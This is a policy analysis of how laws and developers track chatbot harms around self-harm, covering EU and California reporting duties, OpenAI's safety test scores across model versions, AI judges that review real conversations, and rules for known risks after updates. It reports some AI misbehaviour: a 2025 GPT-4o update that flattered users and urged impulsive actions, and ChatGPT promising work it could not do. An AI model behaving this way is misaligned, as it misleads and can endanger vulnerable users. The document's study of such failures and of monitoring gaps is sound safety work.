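The EU AI Act's rules for models matter more for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had to assess and reduce those risks, which can include risks to public mental health. Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

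Article 55 requires only that companies report incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

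### Whether a suicide would be reportable in the EU

The Code covers deaths that a model's involvement led to "directly or indirectly", and deaths where the company suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood". Suppose a user in Spain dies by suicide, and the family sends the developer a log in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts. The developer would have good reason to suspect a link and should report the death within 10 days. If the log contained only help with homework, the developer would not have to report the death.

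Many cases would fall in between. A person might confide in a chatbot for weeks, receive a crisis number several times and gradually stop talking to friends. Most drug-safety experts would probably rate the chatbot's role as "possible". The device rules require a report once a causal link is "reasonably possible". "Reasonable likelihood" sounds like a higher standard, and a developer that wanted to report few deaths could interpret it as one.

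According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reporting duty applies if the harm can be attributed to the model rather than the system built around it. A developer might therefore blame a classifier that missed a self-harm signal, though this would be a weak defence if the model itself wrote the dangerous answer. The problem is more serious for a small companion app that runs on another company's model. The app's maker has the conversations, but Article 55 puts the duty on the model's provider, which may never learn of a user's death.

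The AI Act and the Code both require companies to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse it. One developer could have clinicians check a random sample after every update, while another could mainly review complaints. The device rules on trend reports are stricter because they require manufacturers to choose the expected rate and the statistical method in advance.

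The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban can cover a system because of effects its provider did not intend. The Commission's example is a therapy chatbot that nudges people with mental disabilities towards harmful behaviour. If monitoring showed that a chatbot did this to teenagers, the developer would have to change the product or withdraw it from the EU, not just report the incidents.

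The table lists the main notices and reports these laws require from the developer of a large general-purpose chatbot, assuming it counts as a companion chatbot under California law.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | None; covers all crisis referrals in a calendar year | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes |
| Adam's Law | Credible, imminent threat to a child | As soon as practicable | Linked parent, unless the company offers direct access to a crisis line | No |
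| Adam's Law | Known death or serious self-harm of a child | As soon as practicable | Parent, if practicable | No |
| Adam's Law | Completed audit | 30 business days | Attorney general | Short summary within 90 days |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Death linked to the model | 10 days | AI Office, possibly national authorities | No duty to publish |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to health linked to the model | 15 days | AI Office, possibly national authorities | No duty to publish |

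Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports. Of these, only the EU's rules could require a developer to report an individual adult's suicide to an authority. In Britain, Australia or China, a developer would have to report such a death only if a broader law applied, such as Britain's medical device rules for a chatbot sold as a treatment.

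## What developers record and publish

Few of these laws have produced public figures yet, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. OpenAI has published more figures from real use than its competitors, and its documents also show how much a company can measure without disclosing it.

### Test results and figures from real use

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into four stages: two of training, one of testing before release, and a last one in which "we monitor usage and take appropriate actions". It also lists the ways OpenAI publishes results, including system cards (documents with safety test results for a particular model version), an online hub of test scores, and reports on enforcement.

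Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, before many people have used it. The card can show how the model performed in test conversations about self-harm, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI has sometimes published estimates of these failures later. In October 2025 it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, and how far its updates had reduced answers that broke its policy in actual use. No law requires OpenAI to repeat either estimate for later models.

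### AI judges on real conversations

Tests also cover only the failures that someone thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures that no one anticipated. Reasoning models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. They score each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and OpenAI groups similar problems to find patterns.

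Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT promised for hours to do background work it could not do. In another, it helped someone who wanted to make a girl cry. The judges also found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to expect. For example, GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. A developer could run judges like these soon after an update and learn about a new kind of failure long before many users complained.

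The method is less suited to counting failures. If the user's mood gets worse in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, a search limited to them would miss about nine-tenths of all violations.

It could also miss some of the most dangerous answers about self-harm. Someone who fears being sent to hospital may feel relieved when a chatbot agrees that they needn't tell anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Their mood improves, so the judges would have no reason to look more closely. None of Sheahan's seven examples concerns suicide or self-harm. A developer would do better to select those conversations by self-harm signal, regardless of changes in the user's mood, and have clinicians check a sample.

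The judges' accuracy depends on the model used. GPT-5 found more real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to those of human experts. Sheahan concludes that models from about a year earlier were not good enough for this work. If OpenAI replaced the judge, the number of recorded failures could therefore rise even though ChatGPT had not changed. Bad behaviour was also more common in the test set than in real use, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in ordinary conversations.

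Sheahan says the findings can reveal gaps in the Model Spec and in OpenAI's research, lead to safety work, and "inform escalation where appropriate". The post mentions no recipient outside the company. It describes the kinds of failure the judges found but gives no totals, so readers can't tell how common they were.

### The first report on teen use

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, says that teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the teen conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, posted the same day, described "early progress"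 on ChatGPT for Teens and announced a college planner, flashcards and quizzes.

The average is a poor guide to heavy use. If 98% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 2% used it for 200 minutes, the average would still be under 14 minutes. Those 2% matter most here because ChatGPT's safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations.

The result for break reminders needs a comparison group. Suppose that, without a reminder, teenagers would chat for another eight minutes on average after the point where one would appear, and would be equally likely to stop at any moment. About 46% of them would then stop within five minutes. People in very long sessions may well continue for more than eight minutes on average, in which case the reminders probably do help. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random group.

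The group OpenAI classifies as teenagers can also change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that people enter the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had strengthened this age prediction by the end of October. If the stronger prediction identifies more teenagers who had claimed to be adults, average use in the next report could rise or fall even if no teenager's habits changed.

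None of the figures Reuters reported concerns self-harm. On the day the figures came out, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, partly because parental alerts were missing in the test that OpenAI disputed. Torney and Radesky note that OpenAI has promised new evaluations for under-18s, which would help if they covered the alerts as well as the model's answers.

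### Referrals to the police and the Community Safety Report

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". They concern possible violence, mainly against other people, so the total does not show how many suicidal users OpenAI reported to the police.

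OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not break down its total number of referrals by country, type of threat or outcome. The company said it had 1.2 billion users that month, which would mean one referral for every 6 million users, but that ratio does not show how reviewers made their decisions. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations the reviewers had read. They would have referred one in ten if they read 2,000 conversations, or one in a thousand if they read 200,000. The total could double in the next quarter because more people made threats, software found more of them or reviewers lowered their threshold for referral.

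Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) lists other numbers missing from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the person's account, but it did not say how many chats had been ended or how many accounts had been paused or banned. It also gave no error rate for age prediction.

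In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months on violence prevention and "other community safety issues", which may or may not include self-harm. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says it will explain how its systems detect and respond to these problems, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, the company has not said which metrics it will publish and will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

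A regular schedule is still better than occasional announcements, because readers can compare successive reports if OpenAI keeps the same measures. Separate figures for each model would help, since the default for free users changed at least twice in those six months. Developers should not rely on such a report for quick warnings, because some events in the first one will be about six months old when it appears.

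### Reports that already go outside the company

OpenAI does report child sexual abuse material and other signs of child endangerment to an outside body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a US nonprofit, reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

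The total counts reports, not users or children. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same person or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. Drug-safety databases have similar problems with duplicates. But the system OpenAI reports through has features that the self-harm figures lack, including a recipient who can act on each case and a published explanation of what a report is.

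A reporting system for self-harm would be harder to run than the one for child sexual abuse material. Software can match an image against a list of known abuse material, but deciding whether a chatbot made someone's suicidal thoughts worse takes clinical judgement and usually requires reading the whole conversation. US law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover, so OpenAI has less discretion about what to send. OpenAI does send hundreds of these reports a day, so the volume alone would not be too much for a developer.

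OpenAI's figures on government requests for user data are a better model for self-harm statistics in one respect, because they include both the number of requests and the number that led to disclosure, so readers can calculate how often OpenAI complied. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, such as what a user had written, but 1 of 10 emergency requests. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026. Some may have concerned people in danger of suicide, but the published total does not include the reasons.

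The transparency page has no figures on self-harm. A short table like the one on government requests could give the number of conversations that classifiers flagged, the number that staff reviewed and the number of alerts that followed. These totals would not identify any user.

### What other developers publish

Anthropic has described its classifier for suicidal ideation and published test scores for its models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages with clear risk, while GPT-5 scored 91% on deliberately difficult conversations, so these scores don't show that Claude was safer than ChatGPT. Anthropic's score measures the model's replies, so it doesn't show how many self-harm signals the separate classifier missed.

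Google had published no estimates from real use for Gemini when Mengesha and colleagues did their study. In 2025 Meta described its training and its safety updates, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that description.

California's annual reports should give the number of crisis referrals, but no other figure, in the same form for every company that runs a companion chatbot there. They will cover Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and possibly Grok, xAI's chatbot. Families may gain more from Adam's Law, which will require companies to accept incident reports from third parties. A parent who found a disturbing conversation on a child's phone could then report it directly to the developer.

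### Company practice and the rules for drugs and devices

The table compares the rules for medicines and devices with what OpenAI has said it does about self-harm. It leaves out deaths linked to a model, which have separate reporting rules under the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice.

| | Medicines (US) | Medical devices (EU) | OpenAI on self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a case | An adverse event, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and a reporter | A fault or decline in performance that led, or might lead, to death or serious harm | Categories that OpenAI defines, such as answers that break its policy |
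| Trigger | Someone at the company has enough information for a valid case | A causal link is reasonably possible | A classifier's flag, a new model or a planned measurement |
| Deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected | 2 to 15 days | OpenAI chooses when to publish |
| Recipient | FDA | National regulator | OpenAI's own staff, and sometimes a parent or trusted contact |
| Denominator | Often unknown | Expected frequency, which the company sets in advance for trend reports | Weekly users or messages in the 2025 estimates |
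| Version recorded | Lot number | Device identifier | Model name in test results |
| Follow-up | New information within 15 days | Investigation and a final report | New tests and updates, on OpenAI's timetable |
| Public access | FDA's database of reports | Notices about corrections | Figures that OpenAI selects |

Chatbot developers have much better data than drug companies do. A drug company usually learns of a reaction only if a patient or doctor notices it, suspects the medicine and reports it. A chatbot developer has the conversation itself and can record which version answered. It also knows how many conversations that version had, so it can calculate the rate of self-harm signals and compare it with the previous version's within days.

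These records have gaps because OpenAI's judges read only the conversations that users' settings allow. Outsiders may also receive only part of a log. Rijo reports that police arrested a Brazilian farmer after OpenAI gave the FBI information about his chats. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A self-harm report with the same omission would be of little use to a regulator, because the developer can correct only the replies.

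The biggest weakness is that most findings have no recipient outside the company. The FDA can compare reports from several drug companies and notice that the same reaction occurs with similar medicines. If OpenAI's judges found a dangerous pattern that Claude and Gemini shared, their developers would learn of it only if OpenAI told them or they found it themselves. An outside recipient could also question a decision to take no action. A complete conversation often becomes public only after a family finds it or files a lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a California court had brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding by February 2026, and the families' lawyers planned to file more.

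Developers can also change what they measure. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, which it had selected because they were likely to produce failures. In February 2026 OpenAI announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May it said that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%.

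These figures are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's 50% meant a relative rise in safe responses, the earlier models scored at most 67%, far below the 95% of seven months before. Most likely the new tests were harder or "reliable" had meant something else. The 50% could also have been a cut in unsafe responses, which would remove the conflict. But the published figures do not rule out that the models got worse over the winter.

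Introducing a harder test makes sense when models do well on the old one. OpenAI could keep the results comparable by scoring at least one model on both tests. It could also have experts reclassify old records under one scheme, as the FDA did with the antidepressant trials. That would require a developer to keep a sample of conversations from every version, ideally from users who had consented.

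## How an update changes what counts as a known risk

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such behaviour could be dangerous for someone who feels hopeless. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

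A known risk is a harm that a developer has identified, or is judged to have been able to identify, and must therefore manage, disclose or correct. When a product changes every few weeks, it is unclear whether a risk known from one version still counts as known for the next.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

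OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally had good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for some time. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

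Users' approval is poor evidence of safety here, since someone in despair may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A model can also answer a direct question about suicide well and still agree with a user who says nobody cares about them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If changing the system prompt can undo much of the damage from retraining, a careless change could presumably cause similar damage.

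Users had little warning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described the update as improving the timing of GPT-4o's memory saves and its ability to solve problems in science and mathematics. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the model's measurements looked good.

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI did not say what kind of content had increased, but the case shows that monitoring can catch a side effect quickly.

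### Self-harm scores in 2026

OpenAI's system cards report two main self-harm tests. The standard test uses fixed, difficult conversations and measures how often the model's final reply complies with OpenAI's policy. In the other test, introduced before the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant, software simulates a user in a long conversation and responds to what the model writes. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply.

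The table shows both scores as percentages, with the standard test first. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

| Model | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 87.4 / 84.5 | 83.6 / 84.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.3 / 92.0 | 93.6 / 97.6 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.5 / 91.1 | 88.4 / 92.4 | 84.6 / 81.6 |
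| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 87.8 / 91.3 | 84.4 / 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 87.5 / 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 93.7 / 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | 93.4 / 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | – | 93.2 / 91.1 |

In the May card, 2.4% of GPT-5.2 Instant's messages in long conversations broke the policy, compared with 7.6% of GPT-5.3 Instant's. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3, it disclosed that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 on both self-harm tests. GPT-5.5 Instant's rate in long conversations was 8.7%, and OpenAI judged it largely comparable to GPT-5.3.

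The June update to GPT-5.5 then reduced the failure rate from 14.8% to 3.3% on the August card's version of the test. The changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) listed better handling of context and complex instructions, shopping results and formatting, but not self-harm, so users could not have learned of the reduction from it.

The improvement lasted about six weeks. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June version for Plus and Pro subscribers. Sol had a failure rate of 9.9%, which OpenAI reported as a statistically significant regression, but the company released the model anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, had a failure rate of 8.9%.

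OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the most capable GPT-6 model, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in long conversations. But most people who chat with ChatGPT don't use Astra. Since October, OpenAI has used GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chats on paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for free users. In September, it had found no significant difference in long conversations between either model and its GPT-5.6 counterpart.

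### How a loss becomes the new baseline

OpenAI usually compares a new model with the one it replaces, which is reasonable because users would otherwise have kept the old model. But if the old model was worse than its predecessor, the new one only has to match that worse performance. GPT-5.5 Instant was comparable to GPT-5.3, even though its failure rate in long conversations was 3.6 times that of GPT-5.2 in the same table. In September, OpenAI similarly compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done worse than the model before it.

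The May card at least included GPT-5.2's scores, so readers could see the decline since that model. The August table starts with GPT-5.3 and omits the better model from before the regression.

However, requiring every new model to match the best earlier score on every test would be too strict. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update raised the score for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania from 27.3% to 92.6%. If that update had lowered the self-harm score by two points, blocking it could have done more harm than releasing it. A developer could still publish the comparison with its best earlier model and explain why it accepted a lower score.

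### What "not significantly different" means

For the standard test, OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 comparable to GPT-5.3 based on an exact paired McNemar test, which compares two models on the same conversations. It ignores conversations that both models pass or both fail, because these don't help show which model is better. That leaves *b* conversations that only the old model failed and *c* that only the new model failed. If the models were equally good, each of these conversations would be equally likely to fall into either group. The test calculates how often *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the actual results.

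OpenAI does not say how many conversations its scores are based on. If there were 500, GPT-5.3 would have failed 58 and GPT-5.5 would have failed 61. If both failed the same 40, then GPT-5.3 alone failed 18 (*b*) and GPT-5.5 alone failed 21 (*c*). Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 75% of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant.

But the new model may still be worse. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a drop of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 3. A 3-point rise would mean about a quarter more bad replies.

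A smaller test makes it even easier for a worse model to count as comparable. If the new model fails five conversations that the old model passed, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is still above the usual 5% threshold. OpenAI's extremism test seems to be about this limited, since its scores in the May card fit a set of just 53 conversations. If that is the size, GPT-5.5 failed three conversations and GPT-5.3 failed none, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

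A chatbot that has given one bad reply may be more likely to give another in the same conversation, so 1,000 messages from 50 conversations provide less evidence than 1,000 messages from separate conversations.

### Why the same model gets different scores

GPT-5.3 Instant's score for long conversations was 92.4% in the May card but 81.6% in the August card. Its score on a self-harm test with images fell from 99.3% to 87.1%. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, graders and test data change over time, and because it tests the latest versions of older models.

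This also affects how large a regression looks. In the March card, the failure rate in long conversations rose from 8.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.9% for GPT-5.3, an increase of about a ninth. In the May card, the rate more than tripled between the same two models. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 on 16 March, which might explain part of the change. But GPT-5.2's score also rose between the cards, and the release notes list no update to GPT-5.2 Instant after 10 February, so the test or its grader had probably changed.

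Changes in measurement can also make an improvement disappear. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on conversations about self-harm intent had risen from 87.4% in the August version to 93.3% in the October version, and that its score on requests for self-harm instructions had risen from 80.5% to 89.0%. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 89.3% on intent for both versions. On instructions, it reported 85.8% and 94.3%, the same 8.5-point gain as before.

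The cards therefore don't show whether ChatGPT handled long conversations about self-harm better in August 2026 than in February. GPT-5.3 had a failure rate of 18.4% in the August card. If GPT-5.2 had kept the same ratio to GPT-5.3 as in the May card, its failure rate would have been about 5.8%, lower than that of either GPT-5.6 model. With the ratio from the March card, it would have been about 16.5%, higher than both. OpenAI could settle this by running GPT-5.2 on the August test.

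### How much OpenAI's explanation covers

OpenAI gives three reasons to interpret a lower score cautiously. It chose the test conversations because they were difficult, it tests the models without ChatGPT's other safeguards, and it saw no increase in undesired responses about self-harm when it tried the new models with real users.

The difficulty of the tests is a good reason not to treat 7.6% as the failure rate in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain why one model did worse than another on the same test. According to the November 2025 card, the difficult conversations in the fixed tests are typically very long and include bad replies from earlier models. These are close to the conditions in which ChatGPT's safeguards had been least reliable.

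Other safeguards may stop many bad replies. But if they stop nine out of ten from either model, users will still see three times as many from a model that produces three times as many. The safeguards would have to catch a larger share of the new model's bad replies to cancel out the regression.

The results from real users are the strongest of the three reasons, but they may not be precise enough. In the November card, OpenAI says its measurements from A/B tests have "wide error bars" because undesired responses are extremely rare and the tests are relatively small. Suppose OpenAI gives each version to a million users for a week, and 0.15% of them have one relevant conversation each. With the resulting 1,500 conversations per version, OpenAI would have about a 42% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%, and only about an 8% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

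OpenAI promised in its March, May and August cards to investigate why its test results differed from its results from real users. Until it can explain the difference, it should treat the regression as a possible risk to users.

OpenAI's scores may not capture some changes that outside researchers have found, because a reply can comply with the policy and still be less helpful. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a drop in safety questions in ChatGPT for Teens, and Nepal and colleagues found a drop in persistence in newer OpenAI models. A developer that tracks only policy violations could miss both changes.

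### How long it takes to detect a worse version

Suppose the old version fails in a share p₁ of relevant conversations and the new version fails in a share p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about this many conversations with each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For failure rates of 2% and 3%, this gives

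n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The table shows how long it would take to collect that many conversations for one version. It assumes that 0.15% of users have one relevant conversation a week. It also assumes that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, as in OpenAI's 2025 estimate, and that the small app has 100,000.

| Change in failure rate | Conversations per version | ChatGPT | Small app |
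|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 370 | 3 minutes | 2.5 weeks |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 32 minutes | 25 weeks |
| 0.2% to 0.3% | 39,000 | 5.5 hours | 5 years |

Between the launch of GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and 8 October, OpenAI updated or replaced the default model for free users six times. Versions lasted about 36 days on average, and the shortest lasted 13. A small app with a similar schedule would have changed its model several times before it could detect a rise from 2% to 3%. It could detect a rise to 6%, but for smaller changes it would have to rely on simulated conversations or combine data from several versions.

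ChatGPT has more than enough conversations, so the limit is how quickly OpenAI can review them. At five minutes per conversation, eight clinicians would need a week to review 3,800 conversations, and about 80 would need a week to review 39,000. Automated judges are much faster, but their mistakes make differences between versions harder to detect. If a judge catches 85% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the developer needs about 6,700 conversations per version to detect the rise from 2% to 3%.

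OpenAI can do some of this work before release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final reply to past conversations between users and GPT-5.5. Software checked the replies for policy violations. OpenAI predicted that violations of its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. By the formula above, a developer would need about 390,000 replies from each version to detect a difference that small.

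OpenAI used a looser significance level of 10% and did not adjust it for the number of categories it tested, so about one in ten categories with no real change could appear to have changed. The simulation also sampled conversations at random, which is inefficient for self-harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, so finding 3,800 such messages would take a sample of about 7.6 million. Selecting conversations with self-harm signals first would be better.

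Deaths are far too rare for this kind of comparison. At the world suicide rate, a developer would have to follow about 185 million users of each version for its 36 days to detect a 10% increase. To detect a 1% increase, it would need about 18 billion users, more than twice the world's population.

### Three rules for known risks

A regulator could decide what happens to a list of known risks after an update in one of three ways:

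- Under a carry-over rule, every known risk stays on the list until the developer shows that it no longer applies.
- Under a reset rule, each version starts with an empty list, and a risk becomes known only when someone finds it in that version.
- Under a no-worse rule, risks belong to the product as a whole, and the developer must show that each change does not make them worse.

The reset rule has some logic, since a new model may behave very differently from the old one, and warnings about a model that nobody uses could mislead people. But OpenAI's models have repeatedly had trouble with long conversations about self-harm, and developers reuse training methods and data, so it is reasonable to expect an old problem to return.

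#### When an update fixes the problem

Under the reset rule, a developer would have no duty to check that the next version kept the fix. The carry-over rule avoids this, but someone must decide when the evidence is strong enough to remove a risk from the list of known risks. OpenAI's October 2025 scores might have justified removing poor replies about self-harm intent, but the November scores would have justified putting them back. A regulator that removed long conversations from the list after the June 2026 update would have had to restore them in August. It would be safer to mark such a risk as controlled and keep testing for it.

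Some fixes can still work after a change of model. ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger, are separate from the model that answers. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use these notes carefully, so a new model needs the same training. OpenAI therefore tested the fix on several models.

#### When an update makes the problem worse

The carry-over rule could hide a regression. If bad advice in long conversations is already on the list of known risks, a rise in the failure rate from 2.4% to 7.6% would not count as a new risk. Drug safety monitoring has a similar weakness when expected reactions become more common. The list should therefore include how often each problem occurs.

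The reset rule would treat the regression as new, but the developer would have to find it again after every update. The developer of a small app might never collect enough evidence before the next version arrived. A developer could also benefit from frequent releases, since each would clear the list of known risks.

The no-worse rule tests directly for a regression. The developer sets a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate that it can accept, and the update passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase is below that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and both the old and new versions fail 2% of the time. The developer then needs about 3,100 conversations with each version for the update to have an 80% chance of passing.

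When a developer only has to find no significant difference, a small test makes it easier for a worse model to pass. The no-worse rule gives the developer a reason to run a larger test, because a small one gives a wide confidence interval and even a good model may fail. But ten updates that each add nearly one point could still add almost ten points together. The developer should therefore also compare each update with a fixed earlier version, as with a device maker's change control plan.

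#### When the developer retires a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Under the reset rule, its problems with sycophancy would drop off the list of known risks, although its successors might have them too. The carry-over rule would preserve what was learned from GPT-4o. The no-worse rule would too, but only if OpenAI kept the old model or enough of its answers for comparison.

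A retired model may also still be in use elsewhere. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model in the interface it offers to other companies. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, GPT-5.6 Sol will remain available after 23 December through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved cybersecurity users. A developer should keep monitoring a model's known risks as long as anyone can use it.

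Retiring a model is also an update for the people using it, and whether the change is safer depends on which model they used before. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 Instant in March, existing conversations moved to GPT-5.3 Instant. According to the May card, this probably improved responses in long conversations about self-harm, while a move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 would have made them worse.

#### When only the prompt or settings change

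On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. The model's name stayed the same, so the change would not count as a new version under a reset rule based on model names. If every prompt change counted, the list might be cleared several times a month. The carry-over rule would keep the list but would not require a new test.

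The no-worse rule would require a test when the prompt changes, because a prompt can alter the chatbot's answers. But a developer can't test a change it doesn't know about. On 10 January, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on answers at its "Extended" setting, and took 25 days to restore the previous level. Running the same self-harm tests on the live product every day would help catch such accidents, as long as the tests covered every setting.

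The no-worse rule needs an exception for emergencies. A developer should be able to restore an earlier version or make an urgent fix immediately, then test the result. In April 2025, for example, it would have been wrong to make users wait for thousands of test conversations before OpenAI could correct GPT-4o's system prompt. The rule also needs to allow some trade-offs. A developer could release an update that greatly improves replies to people with delusions but does slightly worse on self-harm, provided it disclosed the decline, explained its decision and kept the self-harm problem on the list.

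## What a developer is held to have known

A regulator's list of known risks guides the next update, but after someone has been harmed, judges and juries must decide what the developer knew or should have known at the time. Families who sue over chatbots mostly rely on ordinary product liability law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they typically claim that the design was defective, that the company failed to warn users and that it negligently left out reasonable safeguards.

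### Tests of knowledge

| Test | What the family has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Someone at the company knew of the danger | An email or a test result |
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable developer would have known | Published research, complaints or a competitor's test |
| Foreseeable misuse | The developer could have expected people to use the product this way | Training and policies on self-harm conversations |
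| Duty after sale | The developer later learned of the danger, or should have, and did not warn users or fix it | Monitoring results after an update |

In California, a strict liability claim for failure to warn covers risks that were "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge available when the company supplied the product. In a negligence claim, the standard is what a reasonably careful company would have known and done. A family can therefore win either claim without proving that the company actually knew of the risk.

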